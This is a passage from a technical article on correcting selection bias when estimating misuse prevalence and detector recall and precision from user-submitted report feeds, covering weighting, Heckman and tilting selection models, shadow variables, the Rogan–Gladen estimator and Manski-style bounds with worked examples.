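In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied for the Delphi Group that the survey performs well at its intended goals and that Meng's framework covers only one goal, estimating a population average. The survey's stated purpose was to compare places, times and groups. The evidence on comparisons is mixed. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey overestimated the growth in vaccination, and that its state rankings agreed poorly with the CDC's in March but much better in May. Yang and colleagues found larger effective sample sizes for changes over time and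 for differences between men and women than for overall rates.

If the selection ratio stays constant, a misuse feed gives the right trend in odds but exaggerates the trend in percentage points. Suppose true prevalence rises from 2% to 4% while the ratio stays at 10. The feed's prevalence rises from 16.9% to 29.4%, a change of more than 12 points instead of 2. But the odds of misuse grow by a factor of 2.04 in both the feed and the population, because the ratio cancels. If a news story about voice cloning leads people to submit more harmless recordings, the ratio changes, and the feed can show a fall in misuse that never happened.

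### When the labels in the feed are wrong too

Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected that the framework does not account for measurement error. People may misreport whether they are vaccinated, and the surveys worded the question differently. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer, while the other two asked directly. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their data defect correlation includes any such errors along with selection. Comparing an estimate with a benchmark for the total therefore shows the size of the error, but not how much comes from selection and how much from measurement.

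In a misuse feed, the equivalent problem is a submitted item with the wrong label. Such mistakes would matter less if they were unrelated to submission, but the signs that made a user suspicious can also sway the labeller, who may have read the user's complaint. Labels can also rely on other detectors, as some of the audio labels in Deepfake-Eval-2024 did.

Weighting can't repair these mistakes and sometimes magnifies them. Even if an evaluator knew the correct submission probability of every item in the running example, mislabelling half of the submitted subtle misuse as benign would lower weighted prevalence from 2% to 1.5% and raise weighted recall from 67.5% to 76.7%. Recall rises because the mislabelled cases, which are harder for the detector to catch, no longer count as misuse.

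Now suppose they label all the misuse correctly but mark 2% of the benign items as misuse because those items look suspicious. These 196 errors raise the feed's unweighted prevalence only from 16.9% to 18.6%. But each has a weight of 100, so together they count as 19,600 items, nearly as many as all the real misuse, and weighted prevalence doubles to 4%.

The detector's measured score depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labellers. If it flags the mislabelled items no more often than other benign items, its weighted recall falls to 35%, because it correctly leaves nearly all of them unflagged and the evaluator counts those decisions as misses. If the same signs mislead both the detector and the labellers, and all 98 of the detector's false alarms are among the 196 mislabelled items, its measured precision is 100%, although its true precision is 58%.

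### Whether more features would help

Evaluators can try to fix this by recording enough about each item that its label no longer helps predict whether users submit it. This can work if they record the features users react to when deciding what to submit.

Suppose the submission rates of 10% and 1% arise because users respond to a visible glitch, which appears in 80% of misuse items and 5% of benign ones. Users submit 12.4% of items with the glitch and 0.4% of those without it, regardless of label. If a program can detect the glitch in both the feed and the reference sample, submission is ignorable given that feature, and weights of about 8 and 250 bring the estimate to exactly 2%. Weighting also increases random error, because only 16 of the 2,000 misuse items in the feed have no glitch, and those 16 are weighted to represent 4,000.

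Weighting fails when users know something that the evaluator can't record for unsubmitted items, such as whether they lost money after a phone call. Weighting on a feature may then reduce the bias in one measure and increase it in another. An example of such a feature is the flag from the detector under test, which is strongly related to the label and which the evaluator can compute for every item in a reference sample.

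| Weighted by | Prevalence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 84% | 94% |
| Language | 16.4% | 84% | 94% |
| The detector's flag | 5.3% | 41% | 94% |
| Truth | 2% | 67.5% | 58% |

Weighting by the flag removes most of the error in prevalence, but the recall estimate changes from being much too high to being too low by an even larger margin. The feed contains 320 misuse items that the detector missed. Each gets a weight of 97, mainly because users rarely submit unflagged benign items, so together they count as about 31,000 missed items when there are really 6,500. Precision doesn't change, because every flagged item gets the same weight.

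Weighting by some features makes even the prevalence estimate worse. Suppose half of the items appear in an app with a report button beside every post, and half in an app where reporting means filling in a long form. Misuse prevalence is 2% in both. Users of the first app submit 15% of misuse and 1.9% of benign items. Users of the second report only when they are fairly sure, and submit 5% of misuse and 0.1% of benign items. The feed again holds 2,000 misuse and 9,800 benign items, so its unweighted prevalence is 16.9%. But misuse makes up 14% of the submissions from the first app and 51% of those from the second. Weighting by app gives each app half of the total weight, which nearly doubles the estimate to 32%. The estimate rises because users of the second app are more selective and submit fewer items, so weighting gives each of their submissions more influence, even though misuse is equally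 common in both apps.

Weighting by a feature can also make an estimate worse by removing an error that was offsetting another. In the language example, suppose users of language A, where misuse is rarer, submit 18% of misuse and 1.8% of benign items, while users of language B submit 2% and 0.2%. The selection ratio is 10 in both languages. Most submissions now come from users of language A, which pulls the unweighted estimate down to 10.8%. Weighting by language corrects this imbalance and puts the estimate back at 16.4%, further from the true rate.

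An evaluator who adds features one at a time therefore can't judge progress by whether the estimate changes. A change means that at least one of the two versions was wrong, but the newer one isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The estimate may also stop changing because the remaining features are unrelated to why people submit misuse. It is better to choose features based on what submitters saw, what they suspected and how easy it was to report. Features that affect only the ease of reporting, like the button and the form, are poor choices for weights, but they can serve as selection instruments in a model that lets submission depend on the label.

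## Selection models that let submission depend on the label

Weighting assumes that the label has no effect on submission among items with the same recorded features. A selection model drops this assumption and describes the label and submission together, with a parameter for how strongly one depends on the other. The feed alone is not enough to estimate that parameter, so the evaluator also needs either an assumption about the shape of a distribution or an extra variable with a known connection to submission or to the label.

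### Heckman's model

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known selection model and applied it to women's work. Researchers see wages only for women who have jobs, and women who could earn more may be more likely to take a job. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the resulting bias as an ordinary omitted-variable problem and derives the omitted variable.

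The model has two equations. For an outcome on a scale, such as a harm score, they are:

score = a + b × features + ε

urge to submit = c + d × features + e × instrument + u

A user submits an item when the urge is above zero, and the evaluator sees the score only for those items. The errors ε and u stand for everything the evaluator didn't record. In the model, they follow a joint normal distribution and can be correlated. If the correlation is positive, the unrecorded factors that make an item more harmful also make users more likely to submit it.

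Among submitted items, the average score is then

a + b × features + k × λ

where k is the covariance of the two errors (with u scaled to have a standard deviation of 1). The *inverse Mills ratio*, λ, is the height of the normal curve at the submission threshold divided by the submission probability. It is 2.67 when users submit 1% of items, 2.06 when they submit 5%, and zero when they submit everything. Heckman's method first predicts submission with a probit regression, which is based on the normal curve, and calculates λ for each item. It then regresses the score on the features and λ, using only the submitted items.

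The instrument in the second equation is a *selection instrument*, a variable that changes the chance of submission but does not affect the outcome. Suppose a platform shows a reporting prompt beside a random half of its items, and the prompt raises the submission rate from 1% to 5%. Submitted items have an average harm score of 56.7 without the prompt and 50.6 with it. The average falls because easier reporting brings in milder cases. The score drops by about 6 points while λ drops by 0.6, so k is about 10. Extending the line to λ = 0 gives an average of about 30 for the whole population.

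Without the prompt, every item in this example would have the same λ, so the regression could not separate k × λ from the constant a. Recorded features can make λ vary, but if they also affect the score, the regression can separate the two effects only because λ is a curved function of the features. That curve comes from assuming normal errors. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, note that Heckman's model generally cannot be identified without this assumption.

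An instrument reduces the reliance on the normal curve but doesn't end it, because the evaluator still has to extrapolate from a 5% submission rate to 100%. Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization*, describe an alternative that assumes a constant gap between the average outcomes of selected and unselected cases, whatever the value of the instrument. The average among submitted items is then

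population average + gap × (1 − submission rate)

For the two averages above, this formula gives a gap of about 150 points and a population average below −90, which is impossible for a score that starts at zero. The prompt is a valid instrument in both calculations. The impossible average shows that the constant gap is a bad assumption here, but with other numbers both calculations could give reasonable-looking answers. In their simulations, Gkatzionis and colleagues found that both methods can reduce selection bias, though sometimes with large standard errors.

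### Selection instruments with a yes-or-no label

For a yes-or-no label, the score equation becomes a second threshold equation, in which an item is misuse if an unobserved tendency is above zero. The average of such a label isn't linear in λ, so analysts usually replace the two-step method with a maximum-likelihood fit of both equations at once. The correlation between the errors still represents the dependence between submission and the label. In the running example, the feed's 2,000 misuse and 9,800 benign items could come from a population with 2% misuse and a correlation of about 0.46, or from one with 16.9% misuse and no correlation.

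A selection instrument alone isn't enough to identify the model's parameters. For a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no instrument, Sun and colleagues count six unknowns: the share of misuse, the share of items with the instrument, and four submission probabilities, one for each combination of label and instrument. The data provide only five independent equations. One further assumption can make the parameters identifiable, for instance that the instrument multiplies the odds of submission by the same factor for misuse and benign items.

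Suppose the platform in the running example shows its prompt beside a random half of the million items, and the prompt doubles the odds of submission for items of both labels. In that half, users then submit 18.2% of misuse items instead of 10%, and 1.98% of benign items instead of 1%.

| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the population | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Misuse in the feed | 1,000 | 1,818 |
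| Benign items in the feed | 4,900 | 9,703 |
| Misuse as a share of the feed | 16.9% | 15.8% |

Randomisation makes the number of misuse items about the same in both halves. The evaluator doesn't know this number, but can look for the value at which the prompt has multiplied both odds by the same factor. The only such value is 10,000 in each half, so the evaluator correctly estimates the prevalence at 2%.

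The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the assumption about odds. If the prompt had doubled the *probabilities* instead, users would have submitted 20% of misuse rather than 18.2%, and the prompted half of the feed would hold 2,000 misuse and 9,800 benign items. The same calculation would then give a prevalence of 16.9%, which is the share of misuse in that half of the feed, so it would correct none of the bias. Nobody can tell in advance whether a prompt will bring in 18.2% or 20% of misuse. Even if the assumption about odds is right, chance error in these counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 10%.

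The prompt is more dependable as a test of whether submission depends on the label. If submission were ignorable, misuse would make up the same share of the feed in both halves, so a clear difference is evidence that it isn't. Finding no difference proves little, as the case of doubled probabilities shows.

Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, ran such a test with randomised payments for taking part in a labour market survey. They could check the results against administrative records covering the whole population. Participants and nonparticipants differed greatly, even after correction for recorded characteristics, and the randomised payments showed substantial bias. Existing methods for removing this bias gave either very wide ranges or estimates far from the truth. Their own model, which allows for two unobserved differences in how people decide to take part,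 came closer to the truth.

A randomised instrument must also have a real effect on submission. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) used random incentives and reminders as instruments in a Heckman correction for a survey of academics. Completion rose from 1.9% with neither to 4.5% with the full set, mostly because of the reminders. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) used the same kind of correction with 4,388 responses from 131,672 invitations. Both corrections therefore extrapolate from a few percent of people to everyone. In a survey about voting, organisers randomised an advance postcard, the study title, the order of the questionnaire and whether a cash incentive was visible. These features had so little effect on response (p = 0.418) that *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) did not use them as instruments.

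### The tilting model and shadow variables

The other main approach puts the label directly into the equation for submission. Lee and colleagues use the model

P(submitted | x, y) = expit(g(x) − γy)

where expit(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns log-odds into a probability, y is the label (1 for misuse and 0 for benign), and g can be any function of the features x. As in the logistic model from the first section, γ carries all the dependence on the label, but here the minus sign makes it negative when users favour misuse. In the running example, g is −4.6 and γ is −2.4, which gives submission probabilities of 1% for benign items and 10% for misuse.

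Analysts call this a *tilting model* because, once they know γ, they can reweight, or tilt, the mix of labels among submitted items to get the mix among unsubmitted items with the same features. The model allows features to affect submission in any way, but for a yes-or-no label it assumes that misuse multiplies the odds of submission by the same factor whatever the features. If that factor is 11 for videos, it must also be 11 for text posts.

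A shadow variable can identify γ. This is a variable related to the label that has no effect on submission once the label and the recorded features in g are fixed. Suppose a platform runs a provenance check on every item, which raises an alert for 60% of misuse and 5% of benign items. Users never see the alerts, and the alerts have no connection with anything users notice. The platform then has these counts:

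| | Submitted misuse | Submitted benign items | Unsubmitted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,200 | 490 | 59,310 |
| No alert | 800 | 9,310 | 928,890 |

Let m be the number of unsubmitted misuse items for each submitted one, and b the same number for benign items. Because alerts don't affect submission among items with the same label, m and b are the same in both rows:

1,200m + 490b = 59,310

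800m + 9,310b = 928,890

The solution is m = 9 and b = 99. Each submitted misuse item represents 10 items and each benign one represents 100, which gives the true prevalence of 2% and γ = ln(9/99) = −2.4. The platform got these values without labeling any unsubmitted items, and an outside researcher could do the same with a reference sample in which someone had run the provenance check.

The equations have a single solution only if the shadow variable carries enough information about the label. Lee and colleagues state this as a *completeness* condition: within each group of items alike in x, if a function of the label averages zero among submitted items at every value of the shadow variable, the function must be zero. For a yes-or-no label, this requires only that alerts be more common for one label than the other. If alerts were equally common for both, the two equations would carry the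 same information and many pairs of m and b would fit.

*Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) points out that a shadow variable must have at least as many values as the variable with missing data. A yes-or-no alert therefore has too few values to recover the distribution of a five-point severity rating.

### Two meanings of "instrument"

Many papers call both kinds of extra variable an "instrument", including the one by Lee and colleagues, whose instruments are shadow variables. To avoid the confusion, *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) uses only the term "shadow variable". The requirements are close to opposites, as the definitions in *Discussion of "Causal and counterfactual views of missing data models"* (2025) make clear:

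| | Selection instrument | Shadow variable |
|---|---|---|
| Must be related to | Submission | The label |
| Must be unrelated to | The label, among items alike in recorded features | Submission, among items alike in recorded features and label |
| Example | A randomised prompt to report | A provenance alert that users can't see |

The term "instrument" can refer to more than one kind of variable, and using the wrong kind will give a wrong answer without any warning. A randomised prompt to report cannot serve as a shadow variable, because it changes the chance of submission and randomisation makes it independent of the label.

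### How well the methods work

Lee and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 records from South Korea's national health screening programme, using it to estimate the average logarithm of triglycerides, a type of blood fat. They drew a reference sample of 1,000 people and a self-selected sample of about 2,500, in which people with high triglycerides were less likely to appear. Sex, total cholesterol and haemoglobin served as shadow variables. The researchers knew these were valid because they wrote the selection rule themselves.

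| Method | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.248 | 0.248 |
| Doubly robust, assuming ignorable selection | −0.200 | 0.200 |
| Selection model with a linear effect of features | −0.016 | 0.048 |
| Lee and colleagues' flexible model | −0.007 | 0.056 |

On this scale, a bias of −0.248 makes typical triglyceride levels look 22% too low. Methods that assumed ignorable selection removed only a fifth of that bias, while both selection models removed nearly all of it. The flexible model had less bias than the simpler one but a larger total error, because its estimates varied more from sample to sample. Under a second selection rule, the flexible model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.6% of the time.

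The results got worse when the shadow variable was only weakly related to triglycerides. With age as the only shadow variable, the flexible model's estimates varied nearly three times as much as before, and the researchers could not calculate a standard error in 51 of 500 runs. The simpler model's bias grew to −0.177, close to the bias from assuming ignorable selection.

Lee and colleagues also ran simulations to see how selection models perform when they aren't needed or their assumptions are false. When selection was ignorable, the flexible model's typical error was about twice that of the doubly robust method. In another test, the shadow variable affected selection directly and the outcome had no effect on it. The doubly robust method remained almost unbiased, but the selection models were off by about 0.3, compared with 0.43 for the uncorrected average. A selection model with an invalid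 shadow variable can therefore bias an estimate that ordinary weighting would have got right.

Estimating γ can run into numerical problems even when all the assumptions hold. Li, Qin and Liu (2023), in *Instability of inverse probability weighting methods and a remedy*, studied the usual method, which chooses the γ that makes the weighted submissions match known totals. The weights contain the term e^(γy), so a few items with large outcomes can dominate the sum. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 20,000 records each, with about a third of outcomes missing and a true γ of 3, the estimates averaged 4.16 with a standard deviation of 7.08. One of the equations also had two solutions, with nothing to show which was right.

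The proposed remedy is to model the outcomes of the observed cases first, then use that model to derive an ordinary logistic regression of selection on the features alone. This avoids the unstable sums, and researchers can check the fit of the outcome model against the observed data. Instability is less of a risk for a yes-or-no label, where e^(γy) can take only two values, than for a harm score or a sum of money lost.

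*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyzes data from a credit study that Bücker co-wrote. A German bank received 9,780 loan applications and accepted 4,000, so nobody knows which of the others would have defaulted. The original study used the applicant's months at the current address as a shadow variable because this had almost no effect on acceptance, but it also had almost no connection with default. It scored 0.33 on a measure of relevance for which Bücker sets a standard of 10. Taking that weakness into account, Bücker estimated that the odds of acceptance for a good applicant were anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those for a bad one with the same recorded characteristics.

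Bücker then examined all 13 characteristics in the bank's data and found no usable shadow variable. Those that seemed not to affect acceptance barely predicted default, and the one that predicted default well, the credit bureau score, also had a large effect on acceptance. Data on 1.8 million applications to the lending platform Lending Club had the same problem. Bücker proves that when a lender scores applicants to predict default, any characteristic that improves the score will affect who gets accepted, so it cannot be a shadow variable. Even if the lender makes less use of a characteristic, it can be a shadow variable only if the part of its connection with default that matters lies entirely outside what the lender's model can represent.

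### What could serve in a misuse feed

A randomised prompt is the best candidate for a selection instrument. Randomisation ensures that prompted and unprompted items start with the same share of misuse, and the platform can check this by comparing how often a detector flags each group. The prompt must not change what people post, so it is safer to show it only to viewers. If authors can see it on their own posts, some offenders may stay away. The prompt's strength is easy to measure from submission counts, but it is much harder to defend the assumption that the prompt changes the odds of submission equally for misuse and benign items. A prompt worded "Does this look fake?" might mostly bring in harmless videos that people would not otherwise have submitted.

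Differences that nobody randomised are weaker candidates for instruments. One app may have a report button and another a long form, but the two apps may also attract different amounts of misuse. Sun and colleagues faced a similar question when estimating how common HIV was in Mochudi, Botswana, where some people refused a test. They used the interviewer's gender, age and experience as instruments. These could affect whether someone agreed to a test but should be unrelated to whether that person had HIV, unless the survey sent certain interviewers to areas where the infection was more common.

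The obvious candidate for a shadow variable is the score of a detector that users can't see. Hiding the score keeps it from influencing them, but users and the detector may still react to the same signs. In the running example, users submit 12.4% of the misuse that the detector flags and only 4.9% of the misuse it misses, so the flag is not a valid shadow variable. Bücker's reasoning about lenders also applies to users, even though users have no scoring formula, because a sign that people use to decide what to submit cannot be unrelated to submission.

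A score based on things users cannot perceive, such as file metadata or patterns in how accounts were created, is more likely to work. It can still fail if careless offenders leave both visible glitches and suspicious metadata while careful ones leave neither.

An independent judgement of the same case could also serve as a shadow variable. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* gives the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, where some teachers' ratings were missing and the parents' reports could fill this role. For misuse, the equivalent might be a later account ban or a bank's finding of fraud. Bans cannot serve as one if they result from user reports. Nor can a bank's finding if people who have lost money are more likely to report than people who noticed the scam in time, since both cases are misuse.

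Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, tested language models as the independent judge. They used 3,300 customer-service conversations from the retailer JD.com, all with satisfaction ratings from human annotators. Language models simulated customers' decisions about whether to leave a rating, and separate prompts had a model assess each conversation. Among conversations with the same true rating, the chance of leaving a rating differed by less than 4.5 percentage points across AI assessments. Using the assessments as shadow variables narrowed the range of possible average ratings from 2.05 points to 0.23.

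The best assessments came from prompts that asked factual questions from an auditor's point of view, such as whether the problem had been resolved. Prompts that imitated a customer risked picking up traits that also affected that customer's willingness to respond. For a misuse feed, this suggests asking a model whether a message requests payment to a new account rather than whether it would alarm the recipient. But language models also simulated the customers' decisions in this experiment, and real people may react to things the simulated customers ignored.

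Nobody can confirm that a shadow variable is valid without labels for some unsubmitted items, but if two candidates give different prevalence estimates, at least one of them must be invalid. In the running example, the provenance alert gives an estimate of 2% and the detector's flag gives a different one.

### Estimating prevalence from a detector's flags

To see what the detector gives, start with the share of all items that it flags:

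flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Machine-learning researchers use the same idea for *label shift*, where the mix of labels differs between two datasets but items with the same label look alike in both. With more than two labels, a table of error rates replaces recall and the false positive rate. For a yes-or-no label, the formula gives the same answer as the pair of equations for m and b, with the detector's flag in place of the provenance alert.

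In the running example, the detector flags 23,300 of the million items, or 2.33%. An evaluator who takes the recall of 84% and the false positive rate of 1% from the feed gets

(2.33 − 1) / (84 − 1) = 1.6%

This estimate is far closer to the true 2% than the feed's 16.9%. The remaining error comes from the recall, which is inflated because the feed has too many conspicuous items. The inflated recall leads the evaluator to underestimate how many misuse items produced the flags. With the correct recall of 67.5%, the formula gives (2.33 − 1) / (67.5 − 1) = 2%.

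The error goes in the opposite direction if users mostly submit cases that are hard to judge, as the users who contributed to Deepfake-Eval-2024 often did. In the earlier example of such a feed, measured recall was 51%, which would give an estimated prevalence of 2.7%.

Combining the estimated prevalence of 1.6% with the feed's recall of 84% gives a precision of 58%, which is almost exactly right. Re-basing the feed to the true prevalence of 2% gave 63%, because it combined a correct prevalence with an inflated recall. Here the prevalence is too low and the recall too high, and the two errors nearly cancel because the evaluator knows how many items the detector flagged and has a good estimate of how many of those flags are false. The method does not correct recall, which stays at 84%.

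All of this depends on an accurate false positive rate. When misuse is rare, false alarms make up a large part of all flags, so a small error in their rate can change the estimated prevalence a lot. The feed contains only 98 false alarms, and chance error in that number alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 1.4% to 1.8%. Bias could shift it further. If people tend to submit harmless videos that look fake, the false positive rate in the feed might be 2%, and the formula would then give a prevalence of 0.4%. With any false positive rate above 2.33%, it would give a negative number.

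An evaluator can remove the error in recall by recording what kind of misuse each submission is and using a second detector. Take the second detector from the earlier comparison, which catches 80% of conspicuous and 70% of subtle misuse and flags 2.48% of the population. Both detectors have a false positive rate of 1%. Writing C and S for the percentages of the population that are conspicuous and subtle misuse, and subtracting 1% from each flagged share, gives

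0.94C + 0.39S = 1.33

0.79C + 0.69S = 1.48

The solution is C = 1 and S = 1, so total prevalence is 2%. Averaging the first detector's recall over the two kinds gives the correct 67.5%. Nobody has to know which unsubmitted items are conspicuous. The method works because the label now has three values (conspicuous, subtle and benign) and the two detectors together can distinguish them, as completeness requires.

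In a real feed, labellers would have to choose categories in which users submit flagged and unflagged misuse at the same rate, but "subtle" voice clones may still vary in ways that both users and detectors notice. The detectors must also differ in what they catch. If the second detector found the two kinds of misuse in nearly the same proportions as the first, small errors in the flagged shares would produce large errors in C and S.

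### Feeds that contain only confirmed misuse

Some feeds have no benign items because curators keep only confirmed reports. The evaluator then has a set of misuse items and a large collection of unlabelled ones, a combination that machine-learning researchers call *positive-unlabelled* data. The evaluator can still estimate recall from the feed, with the usual bias, but cannot estimate the false positive rate that the Rogan–Gladen formula needs.

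The standard solution assumes that confirmed items were *selected completely at random*, meaning that every misuse item has the same chance c of entering the feed, whatever its features. This is a narrower condition than labels missing completely at random, since benign items never enter. Under this assumption,

P(in the feed | features) = c × P(misuse | features)

An evaluator can estimate the left-hand side by training a classifier to predict whether an item is in the feed. Dividing the classifier's output by c gives the probability of misuse, and dividing the size of the feed by c gives the total number of misuse items.

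Charles Elkan and Keith Noto, who set out this approach in 2008, showed how to find c from items that are certain to be misuse. For those items, P(misuse | features) is 1, so their chance of being in the feed is c. If a platform knows that every file with a certain fingerprint is malware and finds a tenth of those files in the feed, it can set c at 10%.

The items an evaluator can recognise with certainty are likely to be the conspicuous ones, which users submit more often. In the running example, conspicuous misuse has a 16% chance of submission. If the evaluator uses this as c, the 2,000 confirmed items in the feed represent only 12,500 in the population, and estimated prevalence is 1.25%. With the feed's recall of 84%, the detector would appear to have flagged 10,500 misuse items. The remaining 12,800 flags would count as false alarms, which lowers estimated precision to 45% and raises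 the estimated false positive rate to 1.3%.

Letting the chance of selection depend on recorded features is more realistic but brings back the original difficulty, because the classifier then estimates only the product of two unknown functions, the chance of selection and the probability of misuse. If a type of file is rare in the feed, it may seldom be malicious, or users may seldom submit it when it is. The evaluator needs outside information about one function to work out the other.

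Curators can avoid part of this problem by keeping the reports they reject, including those that turn out to be harmless. In the running example, the 9,800 benign items provided the false positive rate that lowered the prevalence estimate from 16.9% to 1.6%.

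## What can be said without a random sample

A selection model gives a single estimate, but it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with data from the feed. An evaluator who doesn't trust those assumptions can instead report the range of values consistent with the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend. Economists call this *partial identification*. Charles Manski began its formal study in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), he recommends starting with no assumptions about the missing data and adding them one at a time, because stronger assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible.

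### Manski's bounds

The feed in the running example contains 2,000 misuse items, and 988,200 items remain unsubmitted. If every unsubmitted item is benign, prevalence is 2,000 in a million, or 0.2%. If every one is misuse, it is 990,200 in a million, or 99%. So, for a population of N items,

misuse in the feed / N ≤ prevalence ≤ (misuse in the feed + unsubmitted items) / N

The width of this range is the unsubmitted share of the population, here 98.8%.

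The same reasoning bounds a detector's recall and precision. The platform can run the detector on every item, so it knows that the detector flags 23,300 items, including 1,778 in the feed. Depending on which unsubmitted items are misuse, recall could be anywhere from 0.2% to 98.6%, and precision from 7% to 99.6%.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

The weakest useful assumption is that users are at least as likely to submit a misuse item as a benign one, which sets the direction of the bias but not its size. Under this assumption, misuse can't be more common in the population than in the feed, so prevalence is at most 16.9%.

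To narrow the range further, the evaluator has to limit the selection ratio, r. With m misuse items and b benign items in the feed,

prevalence = m / (m + r × b)

| Assumption | Lowest prevalence | Highest prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 99% |
| Users submit misuse at least as readily as benign items | 0.2% | 16.9% |
| The selection ratio is between 3 and 30 | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| The selection ratio is exactly 10 | 2% | 2% |

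Researchers used this approach early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when countries mostly tested people with symptoms. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated bounds on New York's infection rate on 6 April 2020, when 1.7% of residents had been tested. Without assumptions about the untested, the range was more than 98 percentage points wide. Assuming that infection was at least as common among the tested as among the untested narrowed the range to 0.8% to 64.5%.

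Manski and Molinari also assumed that 10% to 40% of negative test results were wrong. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that this partly fixes the answer in advance, because the upper bound would be 40% even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead assumed that the test detected 70% to 95% of infections among the people tested, which lowered the first upper bound for Illinois from 46% to 13%. An evaluator who allows for labelling errors should likewise assume limits on the share of submitted misuse that labellers miss. Assuming that a fixed share of "benign" labels are wrong would guarantee a minimum amount of misuse, whatever the labellers found.

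Stoye's formula uses the ratio of the *odds* of selection, κ, rather than the ratio of probabilities. If the labels are correct, s is the share of misuse in the feed and f is the share of the population submitted,

prevalence = s × [1 + (κ − 1) × f × (1 − s)] / [κ × (1 − s) + s]

In the running example, κ is 11 and the formula gives 2%. The natural logarithm of κ is the γ of the logistic model in the first section. For New York on 24 April, the upper bound was 51.9% assuming only that κ was at least 1, 35.7% assuming it was at least 2, and 22.4% assuming it was at least 5.

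### Where a range for the selection ratio can come from

When misuse is rare, the probability that users submit a benign item is nearly known. In the running example, they submitted 9,800 of almost a million benign items, or about 1%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the share of misuse that they submit. That share can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed about 102. A ratio between 3 and 30 means that users submit roughly 3% to 30% of misuse. Someone who knows the platform can judge this share more easily than the ratio.

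Cases found another way can provide evidence about that share. If a bank confirms 200 frauds and 24 of them are in the feed, the submission rate for those frauds is 12%. Confirmed frauds may be more conspicuous than most misuse, so it is safer to collect rates for several kinds of misuse. In the running example, the rates would be 16% for conspicuous misuse and 4% for subtle misuse. If these are the only two kinds, the rate for all misuse must lie between 4% and 16%, whatever the mix. That gives a ratio between 4 and 16 and a prevalence between 1.3% and 4.9%.

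An earlier random sample can also provide the ratio. Indiana tested a random sample of residents in April 2020, and *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) used the results as outside evidence on selection in the official case counts. The sample had its own gaps, since only 3,658 of the 15,495 people contacted took part. Irons (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys*, used random surveys in Indiana and Ohio to calibrate estimates for every US state. Confirmed cases, which correspond to the 0.2% in the running example, greatly understated infections, while the share of tests that were positive, which corresponds to the 16.9%, tended to overstate them. Applying a ratio to another place or month requires a wider range, because people's reporting habits can change.

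A randomised reporting prompt can narrow the range without the selection model's assumption about odds. Both halves of the platform have the same prevalence, so that prevalence must lie within the bounds for each half. In the earlier example, the prompted half had 1,818 misuse and 9,703 benign submissions from 500,000 items. If users are at least as likely to submit misuse as benign items, prevalence in that half is between 0.36% and 15.8%. This range lies inside the unprompted half's range, so it also bounds prevalence on the whole platform. The improvement is small, but it relies only on the randomisation and the direction of the bias.

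### Tipping points

Sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under different assumptions about the missing data. Often the most useful result to report is the *tipping point*, the value at which a conclusion reverses. Suppose a platform will hire more reviewers if prevalence is above 1%. The feed supports hiring unless the selection ratio exceeds 20.2, or equivalently, γ exceeds 3.2. Readers can judge whether users could plausibly be 20 times as likely to submit misuse as benign items.

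Recall needs a different ratio. Let d be the submission probability of misuse that the detector flags, divided by that of misuse it misses. With 1,680 flagged and 320 missed misuse items in the feed,

recall = 1,680 / (1,680 + 320 × d)

If d is 1, recall is 84%, the same as in the feed. If the detector must reach 70% recall to meet a safety requirement, the tipping point is a d of 2.25. The detector falls short if users are more than 2.25 times as likely to submit misuse it catches as misuse it misses. In the running example, d is about 2.5, so recall is 67.5% and the detector fails the requirement.

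The range for d should include values below 1 if users might mostly submit hard cases, as many did for Deepfake-Eval-2024. If d is between 0.5 and 4, recall is between 57% and 91%.

Rankings have tipping points too. The ranking of the two detectors compared earlier changes at the point where users are twice as likely to submit conspicuous misuse as subtle misuse.

### Indices of selection bias

Rebecca Andridge, Rod Little, Phil Boonstra and their co-workers developed indices that use the bias in recorded features to estimate a range for the hidden bias in the outcome. In *Applying Non-ignorable Missing Data Methods to U.S. Election Polling Data* (Andridge, 2022), the version for yes-or-no outcomes needs labels and features for the submitted items, but only the averages and variances of the features for the items that weren't submitted. For a misuse feed, a reference sample could supply those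 averages and variances.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a model to the feed that predicts the label from the features. Its prediction for each item, on an unbounded scale, is the *proxy*.
2. Measure how far the average proxy of the unsubmitted items is from that of the submitted ones, in standard deviations.
3. Multiply this gap by a factor to get the corresponding gap in the unobserved tendency to be misuse, then convert the result into a prevalence.

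The factor depends on ρ, the correlation between the proxy and that tendency among submitted items, and on a sensitivity parameter, φ:

factor = (φ + (1 − φ) × ρ) / (φ × ρ + 1 − φ)

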